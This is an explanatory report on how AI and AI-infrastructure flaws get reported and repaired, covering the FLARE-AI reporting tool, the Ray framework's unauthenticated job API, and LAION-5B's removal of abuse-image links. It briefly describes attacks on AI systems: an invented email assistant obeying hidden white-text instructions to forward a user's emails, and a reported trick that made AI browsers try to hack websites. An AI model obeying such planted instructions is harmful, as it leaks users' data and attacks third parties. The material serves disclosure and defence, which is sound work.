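New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027, and it too relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. They may skip the independent tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early but found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot while so few organisations can do the work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy both the California law and the European code.

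Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, which it is based on, is binding. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and fine a provider that refuses. Those experts would know less about the company at first than METR's staff do after months at Anthropic, but the company could not ask them to leave.

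## Getting a reported AI flaw to those who can fix it: the FLARE-AI system

METR's staff at Anthropic can take a problem straight to the people in charge of the model. Most people who find flaws in AI systems have no such contacts. They may be academics, security specialists or ordinary users, and they often don't know which company to tell or whether it might take legal action against them.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) sets out three proposals from a paper the two wrote with 32 others. Researchers would describe each flaw in a standard report. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept reports from outsiders, with a safe harbour for those who follow the rules. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to every company affected. In July 2026, several of the same researchers released FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting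 for AI), a free website that creates standard reports and is meant to deliver them.

### Why one flaw can affect many companies

A flaw in one model could be present in dozens of products and services built on the same technology, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Models from different companies can also share a weakness, and Longpre and Appel report that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones.

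Knight (2026) reports in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* that in mid-2026 the security company LayerX disclosed a way to trick several AI web browsers, including OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. An attacker could persuade the model behind the browser that it was playing a game, and the browser might then try to hack a website. LayerX says the affected companies have fixed the problem.

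If the finder tells only one company, the others stay exposed, and the company that knows has little commercial reason to warn its competitors. Publishing too early is more dangerous than usual, because attackers can try the same attack on every company that hasn't fixed the flaw. Under the 2025 proposal, the coordination center would therefore give companies a set period to fix a sensitive flaw before publishing it, and would handle requests for more time.

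### Twelve ways to report a flaw

Before building the website, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, security bodies and universities. Some security researchers tested early versions of the website by reporting real flaws they had already found.

The table compares FLARE-AI with seven of the 12 systems. CERT/CC is the CERT Coordination Center. MITRE is a non-profit that tracks attacks on AI systems, and AVID is a public database of AI vulnerabilities.

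| Form | Systems covered | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security form | OpenAI's | No | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic security form | Anthropic's | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google AI security form | Google's | No | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| AVID | Any | No | 6 | 13–19 |
| CERT/CC | Any | Yes | 13 | 23–29 |
| CISA | Any | No | 18–20 | 28–45 |
| MITRE | Any | No | 15 | 53 |
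| FLARE-AI | Any | Yes | 6 | 17–30 |

The comparison revealed five problems. First, reporting channels are hard to find. Many AI researchers had never heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and even more were unaware of bodies such as CERT/CC. Some people post jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) on social media instead.

It is also hard to tell which flaws each reporting system accepts. Google defines four categories of prompt attack, but its security programme covers only three and sends content problems elsewhere. Organisations also classify flaws and harms differently, so a report written for one may not fit another's categories.

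The third problem is that forms require too much information, which puts reporters off, or too little, which can leave engineers without what they need. Most forms have a field for the model's name but no separate fields for details such as its version.

Fourth, organisations rarely share the reports they receive. Eight of the 12 systems have some process for coordinating with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors. These processes may therefore do little to help a rival company with the same flaw.

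The last problem is that some evidence is itself illegal. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, a researcher who saves the picture as proof may commit a crime. Only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, gave guidance about this.

The researchers who compared these forms were also building an alternative, so they had some interest in finding the existing forms inadequate. But anyone can check the number of fields on a form. The researchers examined the forms mostly in the second half of 2025, and the companies may have changed them since.

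### An invented report, from discovery to delivery

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in an email assistant. An incoming message contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the user's last ten emails to a stranger. The user can't see the instruction, but the assistant reads it and sometimes follows it. The researcher also finds that the same trick works on models from two other developers.

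If the three developers were OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the researcher could fill in their security forms and CERT/CC's, which together have at least 30 required fields, many of them for the same information. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more.

FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions. The first is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the website stops the normal process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The other two are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could exploit it on purpose, and their answers determine which of four kinds of report the website prepares. In this case, nobody has been harmed but an attacker could use the trick, so the researcher gets a vulnerability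 report.

The form's later questions depend on the earlier answers. It asks what access an attacker would need, but skips questions about harm that has already happened. When the researcher selects the affected products, the form shows links to the policies the flaw might violate. Only six fields are required, and contact details are optional.

The website then creates a file that both people and software can read, with a standard label for each piece of information. A recipient's software could put a severe flaw near the top of a queue or copy the model's name into the company's database. FLARE-AI can also convert a report into the format that CERT/CC uses.

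Finally, the website suggests recipients based on the report, such as the three developers, CERT/CC and AVID. The researcher chooses which of them should get it, or downloads the file and sends it personally. At launch, the website was still a demonstration and could deliver reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, so the researcher would have to send the report to any others.

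### What a developer needs to reproduce the flaw

A report that says only "The assistant leaked my emails" gives an engineer too little to work with. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and the reporter's location. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people can use it through a website, an API or another company's product.

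In the invented case, the email company may have added its own instructions to the model. If the developer tests the model directly through its API, the trick may fail, and the developer may wrongly close the report. The fault might also lie in how the email product handles hidden text, in which case the integrator has to repair it. The location matters because different laws may apply. A session identifier lets the developer find the original conversation in its logs.

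Outsiders may not know which model a product contains, so the form includes an "unknown" option for the model. They also usually can't tell whether the training data or the product's instructions caused the failure.

Models can also respond differently to the same input, so a single example is weak evidence of how often a flaw occurs. Longpre and Appel recommend that reports include the failure rate. Suppose the hidden instruction worked in 14 of 100 attempts before the developer updated the model and in 8 of 100 afterwards. That drop could easily be due to chance. A drop from 140 in 1,000 attempts to 80 in 1,000 would be much stronger evidence of improvement, though the flaw would remain.

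### Delivery does not guarantee a repair

FLARE-AI is voluntary, and agreeing to receive its reports does not oblige an organisation to reply, meet a deadline or release a repair. An organisation may promise these things in its own disclosure policy, but Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that AI companies' policies vary widely in quality and scope, and that many companies have no clearly defined channel for reports.

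According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC's experts will review reports from FLARE-AI and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. They can also issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so that users learn about the flaw. This makes a report harder to ignore, but it is still up to the companies to fix the flaw.

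Longpre and colleagues do not say how many reports recipients have answered or how many flaws they have repaired. They leave to future research whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or speeds up triage. Their evidence so far concerns whether the form is usable, which is much easier to achieve than more reporting or faster triage.

Measuring repairs may be difficult because FLARE-AI does not store reports by default. This protects reporters and avoids creating a central list of unrepaired flaws that attackers could steal, but it leaves the website without a complete record for calculating how many flaws remain open. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* explains that the 2025 proposal had aimed to track whether and how developers dealt with reports. To do that, recipients or coordinators would have to report their progress back.

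The US House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up voluntary reporting and a public national database of AI flaws. It would not require developers to answer reports or fix the flaws. The committee approved the bill and sent it to the full House, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*.

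Other schemes focus on incidents that have already happened. The Linux Foundation announced SAFE, a platform for companies to share AI incidents and near misses (Antipov, *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*, 2026). The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages*). But requiring developers to tell the government what they discover themselves is different from requiring them to answer an outsider who finds a flaw before it hurts anyone.

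### Why someone would report a flaw, or keep quiet

A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a flaw. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic offer bounties for some AI flaws, but Longpre and colleagues found that many programmes mainly cover security. Someone who found an assistant giving dangerous mental health advice might therefore earn nothing, even though the person who discovered the hidden email instruction in the same assistant might be paid. Anthropic had a bounty programme for model safety, but it was open only to invited researchers. Longpre and Appel want companies to widen their bounties to include safety and trustworthiness.

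For academics, publication can matter more than money, and it also puts pressure on the company to fix the flaw. Longpre and colleagues cite earlier research on ordinary software, which found that disclosure made vendors release patches much faster. A reporter who promises to stay silent until the company finishes a repair gives up that pressure, so the promise needs a time limit.

Waiting to publish a flaw makes most sense when someone can fix it. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* generally uses computer security's advance-notice procedure for vulnerabilities that could cause concrete, near-term harm and have a feasible technical fix. It treats most problems with a model's behaviour as a separate category. If the same procedure applied to them, a developer with no known way to fix a model's bias could ask researchers to wait indefinitely.

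Researchers also risk breaking a company's terms of service, which may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". Gathering evidence for the standard report can conflict with these terms. For example, to find out that the email trick works 14% of the time, a researcher may have to run a program that sends the same message repeatedly, which a company could treat as forbidden data collection.

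When OpenAI tried to get parts of the New York Times's copyright lawsuit dismissed, it described the newspaper's testing of ChatGPT as "hacking", according to VentureBeat's *Experts call for legal safe harbor*. The newspaper's lawyer replied that it had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying. The dispute suggests why a cautious university lawyer might advise against unauthorised testing, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would sue an academic who reported a flaw, because OpenAI and the newspaper were already in court.

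*A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* distinguishes legal from technical safe harbours. A company that offers a legal safe harbour promises not to sue researchers who obey the law and follow its disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour adds a promise not to penalise them for their research, for example by suspending their accounts. Researchers may need both, since a suspended account can end a project without a lawsuit.

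These promises have limits. Someone judges only afterwards whether a researcher followed the rules, so vague rules leave much of the fear in place. A company also can't promise that prosecutors or other companies won't take action, which matters when a researcher tests three companies' models for the same flaw. According to Farid Johnson's *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers*, the 2025 paper recommends that governments should require AI companies to offer safe harbours, and that governments should favour systems evaluated by outsiders when buying AI.

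Because of this worry, one label on the FLARE-AI form changed from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations". The early wording could sound like an admission that the reporter had done something wrong.

### Why a company might not welcome a report

Easier reporting means more work for recipients. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that such systems have to deal with a flood of reports, many of them minor, and AI tools that write reports can add to it. Security researchers also warned Longpre and colleagues about reports that differ by only a few words in the prompt.

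Suppose FLARE-AI sends 1,000 reports to ten organisations each, and each organisation needs half an hour to check a report. They would spend 5,000 hours in total on triage. If one trusted coordinator did the first check for everyone, it would take 500 hours, although each company would still have to test the confirmed flaws on its own products. Without a coordinator, the tool saves reporters time partly by giving companies more work, which is a good reason to pay for a coordination centre as well as a website.

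A company may also dispute that the behaviour is a flaw. At the DEF CON security conference in 2024, organisers tested a way to handle such disagreements. Participants received a description of what a model was supposed to do, submitted reports with statistical evidence, and could take disputes to an independent panel. Such a process is possible at an organised event, but a company with a product on sale would have more to lose by accepting an outsider's ruling.

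Bad publicity gives companies another reason to keep reports private, since customers might see a long list of known flaws as a sign of a bad product. A competitor that never looks for flaws would have a shorter list. A shared database could correct this impression only if it showed how thoroughly people had tested each product and how quickly the company repaired it, along with the number of flaws found.

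A report can also become evidence in a lawsuit. If the email assistant later leaks a customer's medical records, the customer could use a dated report to argue that the company knew about the danger and failed to take reasonable care. A company worried only about lawsuits might therefore prefer not to receive detailed reports. But ignoring them would be risky, because the researcher can publish the flaw or send the same report to CERT/CC, and the customer could then argue that the company should have known. Once a report arrives, the company's best protection is usually to investigate it promptly and keep a record of what it did.

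## A flaw its maintainers called a feature: the Ray computing framework

A company can also investigate a report promptly and conclude that its software is working as intended, as Anyscale did in 2023. Anyscale is the main maintainer of Ray, an open-source framework that spreads a large computing job, such as training an AI model, across a cluster of machines. Security researchers told Anyscale that anyone who could reach a Ray cluster over a network could run programs on it. Anyscale agreed, but replied that deployers were responsible for keeping strangers off the network. Many deployers failed to do so, and attackers took over their machines.

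### A job queue without a password

Users submit programs through an interface called the Jobs API, and Ray runs them on a cluster of computers. By default, Ray did not check who the user was. This was convenient on a private network that only trusted colleagues could reach, but if the interface was open to the internet, any stranger could run programs on a company's cluster, read its files and use the passwords stored there.

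The security firm Bishop Fox (2023) reported the missing check to Anyscale on 28 August 2023 and published it on 27 November. Another researcher had reported the same behaviour through huntr, a bug bounty site, which closed the reports because Anyscale held that the behaviour was by design.

Anyscale replied publicly in *Update on Ray CVEs ...* (2023), three days after Bishop Fox published. Researchers had reported five problems that autumn, and Anyscale had fixed four. It wrote that the fifth, the lack of authentication, was not "a vulnerability, or even a bug". Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so on a network of trusted users, nobody can do more without a password than they could with one. Anyscale also feared that a login would be a "facade of security", because users might rely on it and neglect to secure the network. It accepted that reasonable people could disagree, and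 promised to add authentication in a later release.

### Who had the duty, on paper

Ray's *Security* page says that "security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster". It makes "platform providers", who supply the machines, responsible for a safe network, and developers who build on Ray responsible for running only code they trust. After Bishop Fox's report, Anyscale added a warning about exposing Ray without further controls.

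Anyscale had good reason to argue that a password does not make a program like Ray safe on the open internet. Even now, Ray's documentation warns that its login secrets never expire and that anyone watching an unencrypted connection can read them. The deployers who left clusters open had also ignored a basic rule of network security.

But Anyscale had authentication switched on for the clusters it hosted for customers, as it noted in *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024), so it evidently thought a login was worth having there. Nothing suggests that Anyscale withheld authentication from free users to sell its hosted service, but those users did have a less secure set-up.

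Other instructions for deployers made the mistake easier. According to the security company Oligo, the official guide to running Ray on Kubernetes, a popular system for managing clusters, encouraged users to let the dashboard accept connections from every network attached to the machine. The dashboard is a web page for monitoring the cluster, and the Jobs API runs alongside it. A deployer who followed that guide and never opened the security page could end up with a cluster that anyone could use, unless a firewall kept outsiders away.

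### The attacks of 2024 and 2025

Oligo reported in March 2024 that attackers had taken over thousands of Ray servers. The oldest trace it found dated from 5 September 2023, eight days after Bishop Fox's private report and almost three months before publication, so at least some attackers found the weakness without the published report. The attackers mostly used the servers to mine cryptocurrency, but the servers also held database passwords and the keys to companies' OpenAI, Hugging Face and payment accounts. MITRE's record of the campaign, *ShadowRay*, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors attacked.

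Anyscale responded within days. It described the clusters as "misconfigured" and released a free tool that checks whether outsiders can connect to a cluster. It warned that the tool could miss some openings, depending on how a company had set up its network.

In November 2025, Oligo's *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported a second campaign, in which new attackers used captured Ray clusters to find and infect others. The attackers had access to a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of one company's source code, models and datasets. They also used captured machines to try to knock websites offline, so some of the harm fell on people who had never used Ray.

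The published counts of exposed servers measure different things. The "thousands" Oligo reported in 2024 were individual machines, in what it described as hundreds of clusters. Two days after Oligo's report, Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) reported 315 exposed dashboards, based on the company's own internet scans. The figures are compatible because one dashboard can control many machines.

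The 2025 figure is harder to interpret. Lumelsky and Elbaz used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and reported more than 230,000 exposed servers in one passage and over 200,000 in another. They contrast this with a few thousand in 2024 but also call the increase tenfold, which would imply a starting point of about 20,000. Some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that look vulnerable in order to attract attackers, and Oligo had confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or already compromised. The figure is still strong evidence that two years of documentation and press coverage had not stopped people from putting Ray on the open internet, though it is not a count of companies in danger.

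### How scanners treated a disputed entry

The missing check was listed as CVE-2023-48022 on 28 November 2023. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) labels it "Disputed" and gives Anyscale's position that the report is irrelevant because Ray is not meant to be used outside a strictly controlled network. The label records the disagreement, but the CVE programme does not decide who is right. The entry still carried a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

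Most companies rely on scanners that check the software they use against a database of known vulnerabilities, rather than reading such entries one by one. Oligo reported that many scanners ignored disputed entries and that Google's Open Source Vulnerabilities database, OSV, did not list this one in March 2024. Oligo sells a product that monitors running software, so it has a commercial reason to stress what ordinary scanners miss, but public records support part of its account.

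Dependabot, one of the most widely used warning systems, alerts projects on GitHub when they depend on a vulnerable component. GitHub sends these alerts only for entries its staff have reviewed, a rule it already applied in 2021. According to OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), GitHub published its entry on 28 November 2023 and reviewed it on 30 September 2025. A project that relied on Dependabot would therefore have received no alert from that entry for 22 months. It is unclear whether the dispute caused the delay.

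The list of affected versions could also mislead. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) lists only Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the versions Bishop Fox had tested. A scanner that matched version numbers against that list would not have flagged version 2.9, which behaved the same way. Someone later reported the problem for versions 2.9.3 to 2.40.0, but GitLab's *CVE-2024-57000* (2025) marks that report as withdrawn because it duplicated the disputed entry.

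Other security teams did pass on the warning. Tenable's *Ray Dashboard Job RCE (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024), a scanner check published that April, rates the problem critical and advises users to review their network boundary. The University of California, San Francisco, relayed Bishop Fox's findings to its staff in *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in the Anyscale Ray AI Framework*. The software company Red Hat did not open its tracking entry, *Ray Job Submission Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025), until August of that year.

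Anyscale therefore knew of the danger from August 2023, and from late November a deployer with an attentive security team could have known too. A small research group that installed Ray from a guide and relied on automatic alerts might reasonably have thought it was safe. The industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the CVE entry or the Jobs API in the dashboard, and the people whose records were in the exposed databases had no way of knowing about the danger.

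The dispute also disrupted the usual repair routine, in which a scanner prompts a company to install a newer version. No newer version removed this problem, so each deployer had to work out whether outsiders could reach its cluster and then change its network.

### Optional authentication, then a new default

Anyscale kept its promise two years later. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) describes a system in which every machine and user must present a token, a shared secret that works like a password. The announcement came three days after Oligo's second report, but the feature required changes to nearly every part of Ray, so work on it must have begun earlier. It became available in Ray 2.52.0 on 26 November 2025.

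Saglam had written that authentication would at first be "opt-out", which normally means on by default, but it was off by default. On the day of the release, the security company VulnCheck registered a new CVE entry for that setting alone. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray token authentication disabled by default insecure configuration* scores its severity at 9.3 out of 10.

The entry lasted six days. According to the National Vulnerability Database, the entry was not a valid vulnerability under "the vendor's product security model" and conflicted with the disputed entry from 2023. One good reason to defer to the vendor's model is that many programs run code for their users, and a catalogue that listed all of them as vulnerable would be useless. But deferring also lets a vendor keep a dangerous default out of the catalogue by documenting that users must protect themselves. OSV's *Ray's New Token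 Authentication is Disabled By Default* (2025) shows that GitHub's version of the warning was still listed in February 2026, so whether a deployer saw it depended on which database its scanner used.

A related flaw then weakened the argument that a trusted network was enough protection. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that a malicious web page could run commands through Ray on a visitor's computer, even if the developer had exposed nothing to the internet. Anyscale accepted this one as a vulnerability and fixed it in version 2.52.0. In August 2026 CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers were exploiting and gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it. Saglam recommended turning on token authentication as well as upgrading, because a web page could not read or guess the token.

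By November 2026, Ray was changing its authentication default. Ray 2.59 turns authentication on for clusters that a program starts on its own machine. Someone who starts a cluster's main machine by hand without a token gets a warning that the cluster is unauthenticated, but the cluster still runs. The change therefore protects developers' laptops better than the large remote clusters captured by the attackers Oligo described. According to Ray's development documentation, version 2.61 extends the default to every cluster unless the user switches it off, more than three years after Bishop Fox's report.

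### What prevention costs at each point

Anyscale had to build token authentication before it could change the default, and the new default creates work even for deployers whose clusters were already safe. Every machine and user needs a copy of the token, and monitoring tools may need one too. A machine without the token cannot join the cluster, so an upgrade can break a cluster that worked before. Oligo reported that Anyscale had postponed authentication partly because it feared such breakages.

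Suppose deployers run 20,000 Ray clusters, of which 1,000 are open to the internet by mistake, and skilled labour costs $100 an hour. The table compares three ways of protecting the open clusters. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Work required | Total cost | Open clusters protected | Cost per cluster protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning when Ray starts | 40 hours for the maintainer, then 2 hours for each of the 200 deployers who act on it | $44,000 | 200 | $220 |
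| Authentication by default | 3,000 hours for the maintainer and 1 hour for every cluster | $2.3 million | 900 | About $2,560 |
| Separate checks by deployers | 2 hours for every cluster | $4 million | 1,000, if everyone checks | $4,000 |

Separate checks cost the most because deployers do not know whether their own clusters are open, so all 20,000 have to look. These checks protect all 1,000 open clusters only if nobody forgets, which seems unlikely given the Ray case. An on-screen warning is by far the cheapest measure per cluster and reaches people who never open the security page, but in this example it leaves 800 clusters open. Anyscale could have added such a warning in 2023 without settling whether the missing password was a flaw.

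The new default costs much more than a warning, and most of that cost falls on deployers who gain nothing from it, but it can still be worth the money. Oligo calculated that renting the most expensive type of machine from Amazon cost up to $858,480 a year, or about $2,350 a day. Protecting one cluster therefore costs little more than losing one such machine to thieves for a day. Many of the stolen machines were cheaper, but the comparison also leaves out the value of the passwords and data.

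On these numbers, Anyscale was what Varian calls the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, for most of the harm. That doesn't settle whether a commercial maintainer has a legal duty to act. Anyscale also couldn't do everything for deployers, who still had to run Ray on a closed network, since tokens don't replace one, and install the new version to get the new default.

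An integrator can do part of this work for its customers. Red Hat sells OpenShift AI, a platform on which companies run AI software, including Ray. From version 3.0, the platform enforces a controlled network around Ray clusters by default. Red Hat could do this without waiting for Anyscale to change Ray, and its customers did not each have to design their own protection. Deployers who downloaded Ray and set it up themselves had no supplier to do this for them.

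## Repairing a dataset that has already been copied: LAION-5B

A flaw in a dataset is harder to fix than an exposed Ray cluster, which a company could protect by closing off its network. People copy the data, build other datasets from it and train models on it, and correcting the original changes none of those. LAION-5B, a free list of 5.85 billion links to images, is a well-documented example. Its publisher withdrew it in December 2023, after a researcher reported that some links led to illegal images of child abuse, and released a cleaned version just over eight months later.

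### A list of links

LAION-5B is a list of images that LAION, a German non-profit, built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each entry contained an image's web address, its caption and a few automatic estimates, such as how likely the image was to be sexually explicit. LAION did not distribute the images themselves, so anyone training a model had to run a program that downloaded them from the original websites. Stability AI, which funded the project, trained early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on part of the list. LAION recommended the dataset for research and advised against using it to build products.

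LAION had filtered the list with its own software before release, but in 2021 its lead engineer wrote of illegal images that "there's no guarantee all of them are out", according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023). In August 2022 someone reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face, which hosted the list. A LAION-5B engineer replied seven months later that the link was dead and that they had removed it anyway.

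David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, made the full count. He searched for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that may lawfully view such images, checked the results. 404 Media reports that Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside experts had validated 1,008. That is about one suspected entry in 1.8 million, so someone who checked a million entries at random would more likely than not have found none.

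LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from journalists one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Thiel confirmed that there had been no contact. The complaint is reasonable, because LAION withdrew the list as soon as it heard, and a private warning would probably have got it offline sooner. But Thiel said in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) that the study began after an outsider had failed to get anyone to act.

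### Why volunteers could not check the images

The argument that flaws are easier to find when many people look for them assumes that people are allowed to look. In the United States, viewing, searching for or possessing these images is a federal crime, even by accident, according to 404 Media. Most American institutions, including Thiel's, therefore cannot open a suspected image to check it. A volunteer who downloaded the linked pictures to look for illegal ones could have committed a crime.

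The few people who can view the abuse images have special permission. Canadian law makes exceptions for research. Britain's Internet Watch Foundation works under an agreement with prosecutors. Two researchers at Purdue University have law enforcement status and do this work in a secure police facility. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated abuse images, explains that AI developers and hosting platforms in the United States can get lists of digital fingerprints from child protection bodies, but need a partner in law enforcement or a reporting hotline to access the images directly.

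NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images for training nudity detectors, also contained child sexual abuse images, which went unreported for years. Researchers could download it from June 2019, and more than 250 academic works cited or used it, according to 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*. The Canadian centre then found over 120 images of known or identified victims in it, and, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1349*, the dataset came down after notification. Even someone who finds such material by accident can be penalized. Google banned a developer for it, according to the full title of 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*.

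Testing a model is even harder. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) found that none of the jurisdictions it discusses gives researchers a widely usable, lawful way to study whether a system can generate such images. In the United States, the charities that lawfully hold known images are not allowed to run these tests. *Position* notes that the police are allowed to, but can lack the money or expertise.

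### Eight months of matching

On 19 December 2023, LAION took down the list and every derivative it knew of and could reach. It asked everyone else to delete or clean their copies.

LAION then needed to find the illegal links without opening them. In early 2023 it had computed a fingerprint for every image on the list, to stop anyone from inserting false pictures. Between February and April 2024 it compared these fingerprints with about 16 million fingerprints of known images from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian centre, and with a shorter list from Thiel. Without the 2023 fingerprints, LAION would have had to fetch the images again, including the illegal ones.

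The Canadian list produced 1,129 matches, the British list 18 and Thiel's 1,714. These add up to 2,861, but LAION reports removing 2,236 links, presumably because some images were on more than one list. The removed links include all 1,008 that outside experts had validated. LAION also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly exposing children's private information, although LAION could confirm only some of them.

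LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then. The bound holds only for images that the child protection bodies had on file in July 2024. Images that nobody has reported have no fingerprints on file, and the exact fingerprints LAION used stop matching if even a small part of an image changes. Months earlier, Thiel had guessed that the true number could be two to five times what the study had found.

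Publishing the repair was also dangerous. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of ordinary software to see what a patch changed. If LAION had removed only the illegal links, the same comparison would have produced a directory of them. Thiel at first hoped to clean the dataset, but came to think this problem was so serious that websites should stop offering the dataset at all. LAION instead removed about 65 million entries, roughly 29,000 for each known illegal link. People with an old copy can delete everything missing from the new one without learning which entries were illegal.

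LAION released the result, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. A stricter version leaves out about 176 million entries. Users have to state their affiliation and accept conditions before downloading either version, which may make them easier to reach if someone finds another flaw. Thiel praised the improvements, and researchers have since used the new list. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), for example, took its images from it.

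LAION thanks two child protection bodies, a university group and a human rights organisation as partners, but none of the companies that had trained commercial image generators on the dataset.

### Old downloads, and who had to be told

LAION could ask people to delete their copies but could not make them do it. *HABIT* (2026), a collection of videos for training robots, warns the people who appear in it that nobody can recall downloaded copies of it or of any other openly licensed dataset. Even the official site may keep the old data available. *MONET* (2026), a large image dataset on Hugging Face, plans to keep earlier versions online so that others can repeat experiments, but to apply takedown requests only to the newest one.

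*BabelFake* (2026), a collection of real and faked videos, is shared only with approved researchers, and its makers keep a record of who they are. If someone who appears in the videos withdraws, the makers will notify every recipient, whose contract requires them to delete that person's data. LAION had no such contract with the people who downloaded its list. But restricting access also means that far fewer people can use or inspect the BabelFake data.

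American law requires online services to report apparent child abuse material to a national clearing house once they know of it, but not to search for it. It doesn't require them to warn people who have already downloaded the dataset. European data protection law comes closer to a duty to warn users. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) said in its withdrawal notice that Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation required immediate deletion of the material. Article 17 also requires an organisation that must erase personal data it made public to take reasonable steps to tell others processing the data that the person concerned has asked for erasure. Article 19 adds a duty to inform each recipient of the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. When people have downloaded a file anonymously, these rules may require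 only a notice on a website.

Hugging Face told 404 Media that it would act against datasets found to contain such links, but that users are responsible for maintaining what they upload. Negligence law partly determines whether a host must do more than that.

### The models trained on it

Cleaning the list did not change any model already trained on it. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm came from the models, and that probably thousands were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a lightly filtered version from 2022. Thiel's report recommended withdrawing any of these that had no added safeguards.

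Runway, the company that had released version 1.5, removed it from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, the day before Re-LAION-5B came out. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of models that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway a few days earlier why the model was still public. The timing suggests his question contributed to the removal, though Runway didn't say so.

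Other users had kept their own copies. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes one as a mirror of the repository Runway had withdrawn. An archive page on the same platform points to a file identical to Runway's original. Hugging Face therefore continued to host unofficial copies, whose owners have no connection with Runway and no evident duty to make repairs.

Retraining on the cleaned list would not necessarily have made these models safe. Thiel cautions in his report that the illegal images may not have drastically influenced the output, because a model can also combine ideas it learned from lawful pictures. Stability AI said it had trained its own models on a filtered subset and blocked unsafe requests on its own service, but those blocks do not affect copies running elsewhere.

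It is also hard to find out which later models depend on the old list. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that developers have become wary of disclosing their training data. Another open dataset, CommonPool, overlaps substantially with LAION-5B. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and its related datasets, half a million of them in October 2024. Anyone using CommonPool would need to check it separately for the links LAION removed, though the overlap doesn't prove that it contains any of them.

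### MIT's decision not to repair Tiny Images

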